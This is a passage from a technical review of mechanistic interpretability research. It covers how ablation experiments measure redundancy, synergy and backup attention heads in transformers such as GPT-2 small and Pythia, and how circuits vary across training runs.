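The full results give the interaction of each pair of heads under all 2⁸ = 256 settings of the other eight. For each pair, the researchers recorded the strongest redundancy and the strongest synergy in any setting. Heads 3.0 and 5.5 were the most clearly redundant pair, with a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. This fits their known roles, since both signal that a name has occurred twice. Head 5.5 and the S-inhibition heads were the most clearly synergistic combination, with an average synergy of 0.383 and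 almost no redundancy, as expected if the S-inhibition heads pass on what head 5.5 provides.

The details are less reliable. The paper names heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, but their net score of 0.193 is below the average for head 5.5's four pairings with S-inhibition heads. It also describes the name-movers as mainly redundant with one another, although its table shows more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165) among them. Synergy and redundancy can both be present because the strongest value of each may come from a different setting. Taking the largest of 256 values also tends to exaggerate both.

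A full factorial experiment can show that a head's effect changes sign depending on which other heads are ablated. With the other nine heads ablated, restoring name-mover 10.0 lowered the logit difference by 0.235. In the most favourable setting, restoring it raised the logit difference by 0.783. Testing head 10.0 in only one of these settings would have been misleading.

The design does not directly measure the effects of heads outside the list. None of the ten was a backup name-mover, so backups could have compensated for missing name-movers in every run without appearing in the results. Aghilar and colleagues later extended the analysis to 26 heads, but had to sample from the 67 million combinations. Their list of 26 left out three backup name-movers from the circuit of Wang and colleagues and added three other heads.

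Even a small factorial experiment needs careful interpretation. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. He took eight sets of three features, most of them related to the same biological process, ablated them singly, in pairs and all together, and measured the effect on features in a late layer in 200 cells. On average, ablating a pair had 74% of the summed effects of ablating each feature alone, and ablating all three had 59%. Only 7 of 5,000 measured responses were larger than the sum.

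Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are involved and that each feature alone carries enough information. But the interaction is negative in the convention used here, which suggests shared steps or a limit to the effect rather than features that can replace one another.

Overlap between pairs of features is enough to explain the fall from 74% to 59%, without any special effect of three features together. If each single ablation has an effect of 1, each pair has an effect of 1.48 and an interaction of −0.52. With only these pairwise interactions, ablating all three features would have an effect of 3 − 1.56 = 1.44, or 48% of the sum of the single effects. The observed 59% corresponds to 1.77, so the three-way term is +0.33 and partly offsets the overlap between pairs. This calculation is rough because it uses averages.

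*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. The researchers ablated all 15 pairs of heads in a six-head circuit. For two heads in the first layer, the damage from ablating each one alone added up to 2.244, but ablating both together did only 0.732. At least one of the single ablations must have done 1.122 or more, so ablating the other head as well repairs part of that damage. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but the two heads' outputs may instead normally balance each other, so that removing only one upsets the balance.

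### Searching larger sets

Testing every pair is feasible in a small model but soon becomes impractical as models grow. The table compares the number of evaluations, each using 48 prompts on a single GPU. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports the times for single and conditional scans, and the other times are estimates that assume the same time per evaluation.

| Heads to ablate | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 heads |
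|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | 144 (3 seconds) | 1,024 (3 minutes) |
| Each head, with and without a known route | About 280 (6 seconds) | About 2,000 (6 minutes) |
| Every combination of ten chosen heads | 1,024 (21 seconds) | 1,024 (3 minutes) |
| Every pair | 10,296 (3.5 minutes) | 523,776 (26 hours) |
| Every triple | 487,344 (2.7 hours) | 178 million (1 year) |

GPT-2 small has far more edges than heads. Its roughly 32,500 edges form more than 500 million pairs, and testing them all would take about four months at the same speed.

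Ablating whole groups avoids most of this work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses models' weights to sort heads into communities, then tests one associated with induction. In each model, the researchers separately ablate the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour, the rest of their community, and the whole community. Comparing the three results with the intact model gives the interaction between the five heads and the rest of the community. As with any group test, the result does not show which individual heads interact.

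Removing many heads at once can damage almost any ability, so the researchers also compared each group knockout with a knockout of random heads from the same layers. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers had too few other heads for a separate control group. Ablating the community also raised loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. This is equivalent to dividing the probability of the right next token by about 120 on average, so the knockout damaged much more than induction.

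Researchers can search many heads without choosing groups in advance by ablating random sets of them. They measure the score for each set and fit a model that predicts the score from which heads are present. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a linear model, which gives each head one weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, 300 evaluations were enough to search all 1,024 heads for the five most important to school mathematics problems. A linear model can detect a backup because some of the random sets also remove the component it backs up. But it leaves out interactions between heads, so it can't show which heads back each other up.

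Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, also estimate interactions. Their method has three steps:

1. They remove random subsets of inputs or components, keeping each one with a probability of ½, and record the model's output.
2. They train decision trees to predict the output from what remains.
3. They extract the important interactions from the trees with a Fourier transform, which expresses the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of components.

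The method assumes that when many parts have an important interaction, smaller groups of those parts do too. Trees fit this pattern easily because they add one condition at a time. In tests on words and image patches, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one part from an important interaction were also important. The method needed about a tenth as many runs as its predecessor, SPEX, to make equally accurate predictions.

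An OR gate satisfies this assumption better than ablations from the intact network would suggest. If any one of three routes is enough, single and pairwise ablations have no effect, but the Fourier terms average over all settings of the other routes, including those in which the others are missing. The single, pair and three-way terms for this gate all have a size of ⅛. A three-way XOR is the difficult case, because its only non-constant term involves all three inputs. For an OR gate with k interchangeable routes, each non-constant term has a size of 1/2ᵏ, so a large family of backups would still be hard to detect.

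The evidence is more limited for attention heads than for words. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to heads in Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions and found interactions both within and between layers. Accounting for these interactions let them remove more heads than a linear model did. Their search used about 5,000 evaluations for the 96 heads in each group of three layers. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, the paper's own method, with 300 evaluations over the whole model, found mathematics heads about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations over three layers. That comparison concerns important heads rather than backups, and it gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of the evaluations it had originally used.

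In Shapley sampling, researchers ablate components one after another in a random order, record how much damage each ablation adds, and average over many orders. If any one of three routes is enough, the last one ablated is assigned all the damage, so each route averages ⅓ of it. Three routes that are all necessary also average ⅓ each, because the first one ablated is assigned all the damage. The average therefore shows that a route matters but not whether it has a substitute. One order through GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 144 runs, so 100 orders take more runs than testing every pair.

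Aghilar and colleagues measure interactions from a sample by choosing a pair of heads and a random setting of the others, then running all four combinations of the pair while holding that setting fixed. With ten IOI heads, sharing the setting reduced the variance of the estimates by a median factor of 886 compared with using a different random setting for each of the four terms. Much of this gain comes from avoiding the inefficient comparison of runs with different settings. For a three-way XOR, sharing the setting made the estimates slightly worse.

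### Choosing the most damaging combination

Random sampling is unlikely to find a rare harmful combination among thousands of parts. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use gradients to search for such combinations. They divide a model's weight matrices into subcomponents, each the outer product of two vectors, and train a second network to predict which ones the model needs at each token. Removing any combination of the subcomponents it marks as unnecessary, completely or partially, must change the output little.

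During training, the method tests this requirement by removing random amounts of the unnecessary subcomponents, and also by using gradient ascent to find the amounts that do the most damage. The requirement is stricter than checking that the model still works when all the unnecessary subcomponents are removed. For example, two subcomponents may cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing either one alone changes the output. Testing every combination shows that both matter, which a single joint removal would miss.

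When two routes are interchangeable, the same requirement prevents the method from marking both as unnecessary, because removing both would break the behaviour. But the method can mark one as necessary and always keep it, and then removing the other is harmless in every permitted combination of removals. Since the method also penalises the number of parts it marks as necessary, it can omit one branch of an OR gate, as other methods that train a mask do.

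Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Removing random amounts of the others raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Deliberate attacks did much more damage. The researchers measured it by KL divergence, which is zero when the output probabilities stay the same:

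| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Removing subcomponents in the right proportions could therefore be very harmful, even if they had seemed unnecessary under random removal. An attack can cause this harm without finding a hidden backup, because adjusting thousands of weights together can also push the model into a state it would never normally reach. Braun and colleagues doubt that complete resistance to such attacks is desirable.

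### Intervening on routes instead of whole components

Ablating a component disturbs every route through it, so even a clear interaction can leave the mechanism uncertain. For example, heads 3.0 and 5.5, the redundant pair in the factorial experiment, could both send the S-inhibition heads a signal that a name has occurred twice, with either signal being enough. This would be passive redundancy. Alternatively, head 5.5, which is in a later layer, could send a stronger signal when head 3.0 fails, which would be active compensation.

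*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in statistics. If a treatment changes L, and L affects the outcome both directly and by changing X, the measured effect through L includes both paths. To isolate the direct path, a researcher has to hold X fixed, which in a network means freezing the later component.

A two-by-two path-patching experiment could distinguish the explanations for heads 3.0 and 5.5:

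1. Run the original prompt and the three-name prompt, and store every component's output on both.
2. Run the original prompt with each head set either to its original state or to its corrupted output, in all four combinations. Let later components respond. In particular, head 5.5 recomputes its output unless the experiment corrupts it.
3. Repeat the four combinations with LayerNorm's scaling factors fixed at their original values.
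4. Repeat them again with those factors fixed and with every other component before the S-inhibition heads held at its original output. This includes head 5.5 whenever the experiment doesn't corrupt it. The S-inhibition heads and everything after them still respond.

Suppose that the S-inhibition heads add 2 to the logit difference whenever the signals from heads 3.0 and 5.5 add up to more than 2, and that a corrupted signal is 0. Under passive redundancy, each head always sends a signal of 3. Under active compensation, head 3.0 sends 3, while head 5.5 sends 0 and switches to 3 only when head 3.0 fails. If LayerNorm plays no part, the logit differences are as follows:

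| Head 3.0 | Head 5.5 | Passive, free to respond | Active, free to respond | Passive, held | Active, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted | Original | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Original | Corrupted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

Active compensation and passive redundancy give identical results when later components can respond. When they can't, the interaction disappears under active compensation, because head 5.5 keeps sending its original signal of 0, but stays at +2 under passive redundancy. A real pair could fall between these extremes. The change in the interaction from step 2 to step 3 would then estimate the effect of rescaling, and the change from step 3 to step 4 would estimate active compensation. The remaining interaction would reflect how the S-inhibition heads and later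 components combine the two signals. The size of each contribution could depend on the order in which researchers freeze the parts.

The experiment takes little compute once someone has chosen the routes. Freezing everything at its original value changes nothing in the first row, so the three versions share it. Each prompt pair therefore needs ten runs of the original prompt and one of the corrupted prompt. Researchers should also record the S-inhibition heads' outputs, because backup name-movers might repair the final logits even if the earlier signal has failed.

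The order of the layers excludes some explanations. Head 3.0 can't respond to a failure of head 5.5, because it runs earlier. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports three interactions between an attention head and an MLP in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and in two of them the MLP came first. In those two cases, the head could have compensated for the MLP but not the other way round. The interaction could also have arisen in later layers that read from both.

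Most parts of this design have been used separately, but the complete experiment is a proposal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patched several routes together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the four combinations for a head and its bypass. Gupta and colleagues froze backup heads in Pythia, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports freezing backup heads and LayerNorm in separate tests on GPT-2 small. None of these experiments ran all four combinations for two specific routes and then repeated them with later components frozen.

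A sensible first test would use a network whose backups are already known. Most transformers compiled from short programs, which are often used to check circuit-finding methods, are too simple for this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction between any component and its bypass in 99 of 129 such programs. Researchers would probably have to build one small network with a passive backup and another with an active one, then check whether the experiment can distinguish them.

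## Different routes in different training runs

Circuits for the same task can differ because of the search seed or the training seed. A new search seed changes only the random choices of the circuit-finding method, so it gives another description of the same network, like the 12 circuits Bhaskar and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A new training seed changes the starting weights, and usually the order of the data, so it produces another network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. In such cases, we don't know whether another training seed would have produced the same circuit.

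### How many heads carry the answer

A fair comparison of training runs needs a test that does not depend on a search seed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *The price of knowing how a network computes* by testing every attention head in ten training runs of Pythia-160m. In runs where no pair of heads seemed enough, they also tested all 10,296 pairs.

Their interchange test pairs the usual IOI prompt, whose answer is "Mary", with one that differs only in the repeated name. In the second prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". He and colleagues run the first prompt, but at the last word they replace the outputs of chosen heads with those from the second. The intervention succeeds if the model then ranks "John" above "Mary". If it succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs, they count the chosen heads as carrying the answer. They compare networks by the size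 of the smallest such set.

They also ran the test on six models with the GPT-2 small architecture, and a similar test on 30 small recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and store information about it in six hidden units. Their task was to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even.

| Networks | Accuracy | Smallest set that carries the answer |
|---|---|---|
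| 30 recurrent networks | 100% | 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| Ten runs of Pythia-160m | 91–99% | 1 head in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three, 5 in one |
| Five retrained versions of GPT-2 small | 98.9–99.8% | 2 heads in each |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 98.9–99.8% | 3 heads |

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many heads carry the answer. In one run of Pythia-160m, swapping the best single head changed the answer on 99.4% of prompts, while in another the best head did so on 23.6%. The figure of five heads is less certain than the others. No pair works in that run, but the search that found the set of five may have missed a set of three or four.

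The GPT-2 models are weaker evidence that the seed matters. All five retrained versions needed two heads, and GPT-2 small differs from them in more than its seed, because OpenAI trained it separately and the retrained versions rescale their attention scores. On other tasks in Pythia-160m, the search found sets of two to four heads for subject–verb agreement and for choosing "he" or "she", but no set smaller than twelve for continuing a repeated pair of random words.

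The size of the smallest set is not the number of routes in a network, because the swapped heads have to outweigh the heads left alone, which still push for the original answer. Suppose that two heads doing the same job decide the answer, and that together they add 4 to the logit difference. If each adds 2, swapping one gives 2 − 2 = 0, which is not enough, so the smallest set has two heads. If one adds 3 and the other adds 1, swapping the stronger head gives 1 − 3 = −2, so one head is enough. A head can also pass the test without writing the name itself, if it redirects the attention of later heads as the S-inhibition heads do.

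### Turnover during training

The heads that carry the answer can also change within a single run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads the search found ranged from one head to five, and its size changed twelve times between successive checkpoints.

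The same thing happened at least once in every run. He and colleagues compared 161 pairs of successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. In 106 of them, the smallest set changed size at a threshold of 80%, 90% or 95%. Some of these changes may be minor, because a head that falls from 91% to 89% crosses the 90% threshold. Others may come from the search. But in 33 cases the change was exact, since one head was enough at one checkpoint and no single head was enough at the other. A fall from 93% to 29% is also far too large for the threshold to explain.

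Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used ablations to find a similar handover, which they call "passing the baton". They studied how Pythia models use a preceding word to settle the meaning of an ambiguous one, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They scored each model by how well the distances between its vectors for "lamb" in different sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads, two heads in the third layer attended strongly to the preceding word. At every checkpoint, they set the query and key weights of each head to zero, so that it could no longer choose where to attend. Ablating one of the heads lowered the score more early in training, while ablating the other lowered it more later.

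A handover from one head to another during training is better evidence of overlapping routes than a difference between two runs, because both heads belong to the same network. If performance never drops during the handover, the new head must have started to contribute before the old one stopped, so for a time both may have been able to produce the behaviour. But the old head may lose that ability once the new one has taken over. Researchers could test this by ablating the new head at a later checkpoint and checking whether the old one resumes its role.

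### Regular timing, varying location

Heads with a given function tend to appear at the same time in every run, although their location varies. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token, like the previous-token heads of the IOI circuit, in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. He scored each head by the average share of its attention that went to the previous token. In every run, the highest score rose sharply after around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all runs and sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads reached higher scores.

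The head's location varied more. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token head was in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others. Rivière and Trott found the same split when they repeated their attention analysis on nine runs of Pythia-14M. Attention to the disambiguating word always increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended to it most was in the third layer in about half of the runs and in the fourth in the rest. Both results are based on attention patterns. Trott did no ablations, and Rivière and Trott did theirs only on the main release of each model, so these heads may not have the same effect on the output in every run.

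Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked how well heads in general match across runs. They trained transformers of 26 designs from scratch, with 50 runs for each design of two, four or eight layers and five runs for each 12-layer design. They compared heads as follows:

1. They take one head from one run and record its attention weights on 100 prompts.
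2. They compare these weights with those of every head in the same layer of a second run, using cosine similarity, and keep the best match. This allows for the fact that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.
3. They repeat this for every other run and average the results. A score of 1 means that every run has a head with the same attention pattern.

Heads in the middle layers had the lowest scores. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was close to 1 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores slightly but barely changed the pattern, so similar heads appearing in different layers explain little of the variation.

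The size of the dip partly reflects the method. Heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, so each has many possible matches in another run, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. The scores also fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which makes any single figure hard to interpret.

Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made heads more alike across runs. Bali and colleagues compared the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which adds weight decay. AdamW clearly raised the scores in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable. Some of the variation between runs therefore depends on how researchers train a network rather than on the task it learns.

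The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads that write to it. This fits the idea that different heads contribute the same information, but the comparison is rough because Bali and colleagues measured the two differently. For the stream they used centred kernel alignment, which compares how a set of prompts is arranged in each model's activations. Its result stays the same if one arrangement is rotated, while the measure for attention patterns has no such invariance.

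### The same algorithm or a different one

Two runs can use different heads and still compute the answer in the same way. Trott lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond: what they do, when they develop in training, where they are, how they connect to other components, and how they are arranged in weight space. The studies of Pythia found that components developed at similar times across runs, but their locations varied. Whether the runs learn the same algorithm is a separate question, which researchers have studied most closely in small networks trained on arithmetic.

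One such task is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by n, as on a clock face. Trained networks place each number at an angle θₐ = 2πfa/n on a circle, where f is a whole number called the frequency. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways to continue:

- The "clock" adds the angles and obtains the point (cos(θₐ + θ_b), sin(θₐ + θ_b)). This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers.
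- The "pizza" adds the coordinates themselves and obtains (cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b). This equals 2cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) times the point at the angle halfway between the two numbers.

The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because the factor in front is then close to zero and the result contains little information about their sum. The same two numbers are usually a different distance apart at another frequency, so a second copy of the algorithm at that frequency can supply the missing information. The paper reports that networks often run several imperfect copies in parallel. It also reports sharp switches between the clock and pizza algorithms as the researchers changed the network's width or attention strength, so which algorithm a network learned depended on its design as well as its random seed.

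Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reply that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. Instead of interpreting neurons one at a time, they group all the neurons that respond to one frequency. In the first layer, the input to such a neuron is approximately

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

with two constants, φ and φ′. If these are equal, the sum can be rewritten as

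cos φ · (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ · (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

so every neuron in the group is a mixture of the same two numbers, which are the coordinates of the pizza. The researchers then examined a clock network and a pizza network released with the original study. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the disc expected of a pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors first, did look different. It needed four dimensions, and its points formed a torus, the surface of a ring.

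McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued for a common algorithm at a more general level. Their model is the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a trained network, each frequency similarly favours a group of possible answers, though less strictly, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies favour. If the network has learned frequencies f₁ to fₘ, the score for answer k is roughly

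h(k) = Σ cos(2πfᵢ(k − a − b)/n)

Every term equals 1 at the right answer, and the terms tend to cancel at wrong answers. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n, and many sets of frequencies work, so two runs can follow the same algorithm without sharing a frequency. McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out this general algorithm. Whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes, and with little enough detail, almost any two networks that solve the task will match.

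*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, on a wider class of tasks. Its networks learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as rotations or reorderings of a list. The results were mixed. Every network drew its circuits from one family that the researchers could describe completely, but which members it learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. The common family is itself disputed. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later found a different mechanism in networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions.

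### Two ways to sort a list

The strongest evidence that a random seed can change the algorithm a network learns comes from sorting. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to sort lists of 16 different numbers. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. All the networks learned to sort lists of this length, but when the researchers removed the second layer's attention, some networks still sorted perfectly and the rest failed on almost every list.

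In the networks that fail, which Gatmiry and colleagues call two-stage solutions, both layers help find the next number. The first layer appears to supply an upper limit, and the second then searches between the current number and that limit. Single-stage networks rely on the first layer's attention alone. Only two-stage networks can sort lists much longer than those they trained on. Single-stage networks also fail on lists of consecutive numbers, even short ones. Numbers this close together are rare in random lists of 16 but more common in longer ones.

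Small changes to the starting weights were enough to determine which solution emerged. The researchers trained 100 networks for each setting:

| Scale of first layer's starting weights | Scale of second layer's starting weights | Networks with the two-stage solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

One proposed explanation is that the layer with larger weights learns first. If this is the first layer, it may solve the task before the second becomes involved. The split was less clear when similar networks learned to make up a sum from coins, as their reliance on the second layer varied more continuously.

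These networks respond differently to an ablation, make different errors, and behave differently on longer lists. The modular addition networks may not differ in these ways. A difference in attention patterns alone would be much weaker evidence of different routes.

### Evidence from language models

Most evidence suggests that the IOI algorithm is more stable than the components that implement it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the overall algorithm stayed the same during training and across model sizes even when individual components changed. Circuits in larger models contained more components and were more stable, although the components sometimes changed considerably even late in training.

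In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to test whether two models share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to the other model's. The score is 1 if the two models cannot be told apart this way and 0 if the variants are always closer. For GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI, the average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two.

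The method worked well in a test with 600 networks built to follow six known algorithms. Its results on language models are less certain. Models in one family share training data and many design choices, so their activations could be similar for reasons unrelated to IOI. The method also assumes that components outside the circuit do not matter. If the circuit leaves out backup heads, altering those heads may change how the model responds to damage, and two models with different backups could still receive a high score. Neither study directly compares training seeds, because the models also differ in size or length of training.

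### From differences between runs to backups within one

Even if separate runs learn different routes, each run may contain only one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues connect the two questions when they explain why the debate over clocks and pizzas mattered. They write that if small networks could learn entirely different circuits for one task, large language models might learn many separate circuits for a task at the same time.

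Variation between runs and redundancy within a run are independent. Suppose that run 1 learns only route X and run 2 learns only route Y. The runs differ, yet removing X from run 1 ends the behaviour, because run 1 never learned Y. If every run instead learns both X and Y, there is no variation between runs, but each run has a backup. So even when training can produce either route, a given network may have learned only one.

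In single-stage sorting networks, for example, the second layer's attention almost never goes to the number the network is about to output, and Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that it never learned to do anything useful. There is no evidence that these networks also contain the two-stage solution as a backup. Removing the first layer's attention reduces accuracy to zero in every network, but this does not rule out a backup, because the two-stage solution also needs the first layer. A better test would block only the first layer's direct path to the output and leave the second layer's input intact.

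Two-stage networks have overlapping routes, but the researchers had to intervene within each network to find them. They forced either the second layer's attention or the first layer's direct path towards a chosen number. When the next number in the list was very close to the current one, each intervention alone could change the output in about 20% of cases. Most two-stage networks could also find the next number without the second layer's attention when that number was only one higher than the current one. For larger gaps, the second layer controlled the output. The amount of overlap depended on the input and the seed.

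A network trained on modular addition can have several parallel routes, and these can differ between training runs. For example, one network may learn frequencies 3, 11 and 20, while another learns 5, 17 and 24. If the first network loses one of its frequencies, it may still give the right answer using the other two, but with a smaller margin. It cannot use frequency 5 as a backup, because it never learned that frequency.

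The interchange test cannot show whether heads in Pythia-160m can replace one another. Swapping a head's output replaces one strong signal with another, so it would not activate a backup that responds to a missing signal. A run in which one head carries the answer could therefore still have a good backup for that head. Finding that five heads carry the answer also doesn't show that they can replace one another. If each adds 1 to the logit difference, ablating one leaves 4 and the model still prefers the right name, but the effects of ablating several heads add up, so the interaction is zero.

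A direct test would look for one run's route in another run and check whether it takes over after an ablation:

1. In run 1, identify the heads that carry the answer and describe them by what they attend to, what they write and which heads they read from. Their layer and number are not enough.
2. In run 2, look for heads in any layer that fit the description. The matching method of Bali and colleagues can suggest candidates, but it considers only where heads attend.
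3. Ablate the heads that carry the answer in run 2, then ablate the candidates as well, and calculate the interaction. Repeat the first of these ablations with the candidates held at their original outputs.
4. Do the same with random heads from the candidates' layers, as a control.

| Result in run 2 | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| No head fits the description | No sign that run 2 learned run 1's route |
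| Candidates contribute more after the ablation, and holding them fixed increases the damage | The route is an active backup |
| Candidates' outputs stay the same, but the interaction is positive | The route is passively redundant |
| Candidates exist, but neither effect appears | Run 2 has similar heads but does not use them as a substitute |

The first result would need a further check, because a backup may not look like the heads it replaces until those heads fail, as in GPT-2 small. Researchers should repeat step 2 after ablating run 2's own heads. Even if they still don't find run 1's route, run 2 could have some other backup.

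The models for such an experiment already exist. Researchers could ablate the heads that carry the answer in the ten runs of Pythia-160m, then compare recovery between runs that rely on one head and runs that rely on several. They could also extend the work of Gupta and colleagues, who measured self-repair in only one run of each model size. In the Pythia-410M run that Gupta and colleagues studied, most of the repair came from released suppression. Researchers could repeat the measurement on the nine other runs of that model. If those runs rely on backup heads instead, the training seed affects how a network recovers from damage as well as which heads it normally uses.

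## How far the result of a joint intervention can be trusted

Two routes that can each replace the other produce a positive interaction, but so does a network that tolerates one disturbance and not two. Suppose later layers work properly as long as the residual stream stays within a distance of 1 of its usual values, and two unrelated ablations each push it 0.7 in the same direction. Either ablation alone does no damage, but together they move the stream by 1.4 and the behaviour fails. The four runs therefore give the same results as an OR gate.

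### What the replacement value adds

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt, which is what researchers usually want to measure. Spoofing is the harm done by the value that replaces the component's output. This value may make the network treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components and produce activations that never occurred in training.

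To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The researchers find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Like zero, mean and resample ablation, fixing the component at this constant removes everything it conveyed about the prompt. None of the other three can do less damage on average, because zero and the mean are themselves constants, and the average damage from random replacements can't be lower than the damage from the best single constant. Any extra damage they do must therefore come from spoofing.

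Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They also replaced each component's output with its value on a matched prompt that uses different names, which disturbs the network less.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with matched-prompt replacement |
|---|---|---|
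| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing thus accounts for about 89% of the damage from zero ablation and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation.

Measuring interactions with optimal ablation has its own difficulties. If researchers tune the constants for A and B together, A's replacement differs between the single and joint runs, and the measured interaction partly reflects that difference. Tuning also favors any constant that preserves the output, even one that does so by activating a backup. The method measures how well the network could perform without a component, which may differ from how it responds to a particular failure. A simpler precaution is to repeat the four runs with a second kind of replacement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for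 example, found that the interactions they measured between early MLPs had the same signs under mean and resample ablation.

A whole circuit's score also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, Li and Janson achieved 32% less damage with optimal constants (optimal ablation) than with matched prompts, 62% less than with means and 88% less than with resampling. The hand-built IOI circuit can look nearly as good as its size allows under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size did 29% less damage, but very poor under the other methods, where circuits with fewer edges did 84–85% less damage than the hand-built one.

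The published IOI score of 87% also depends on other choices. Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit but left intact some connections between the circuit's heads that are not part of the circuit. Ablating those connections too raises the score to nearly 150%, so the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. On some individual prompts the score exceeds 10,000%. In Pythia-2.8B, a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays drops to zero accuracy when the rest of the model is resample-ablated instead of mean-ablated. This is a clear case of spoofing, because an average over many athletes favours no sport, but values from another athlete's prompt can favour the wrong one.

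### Patching and ablating the same components

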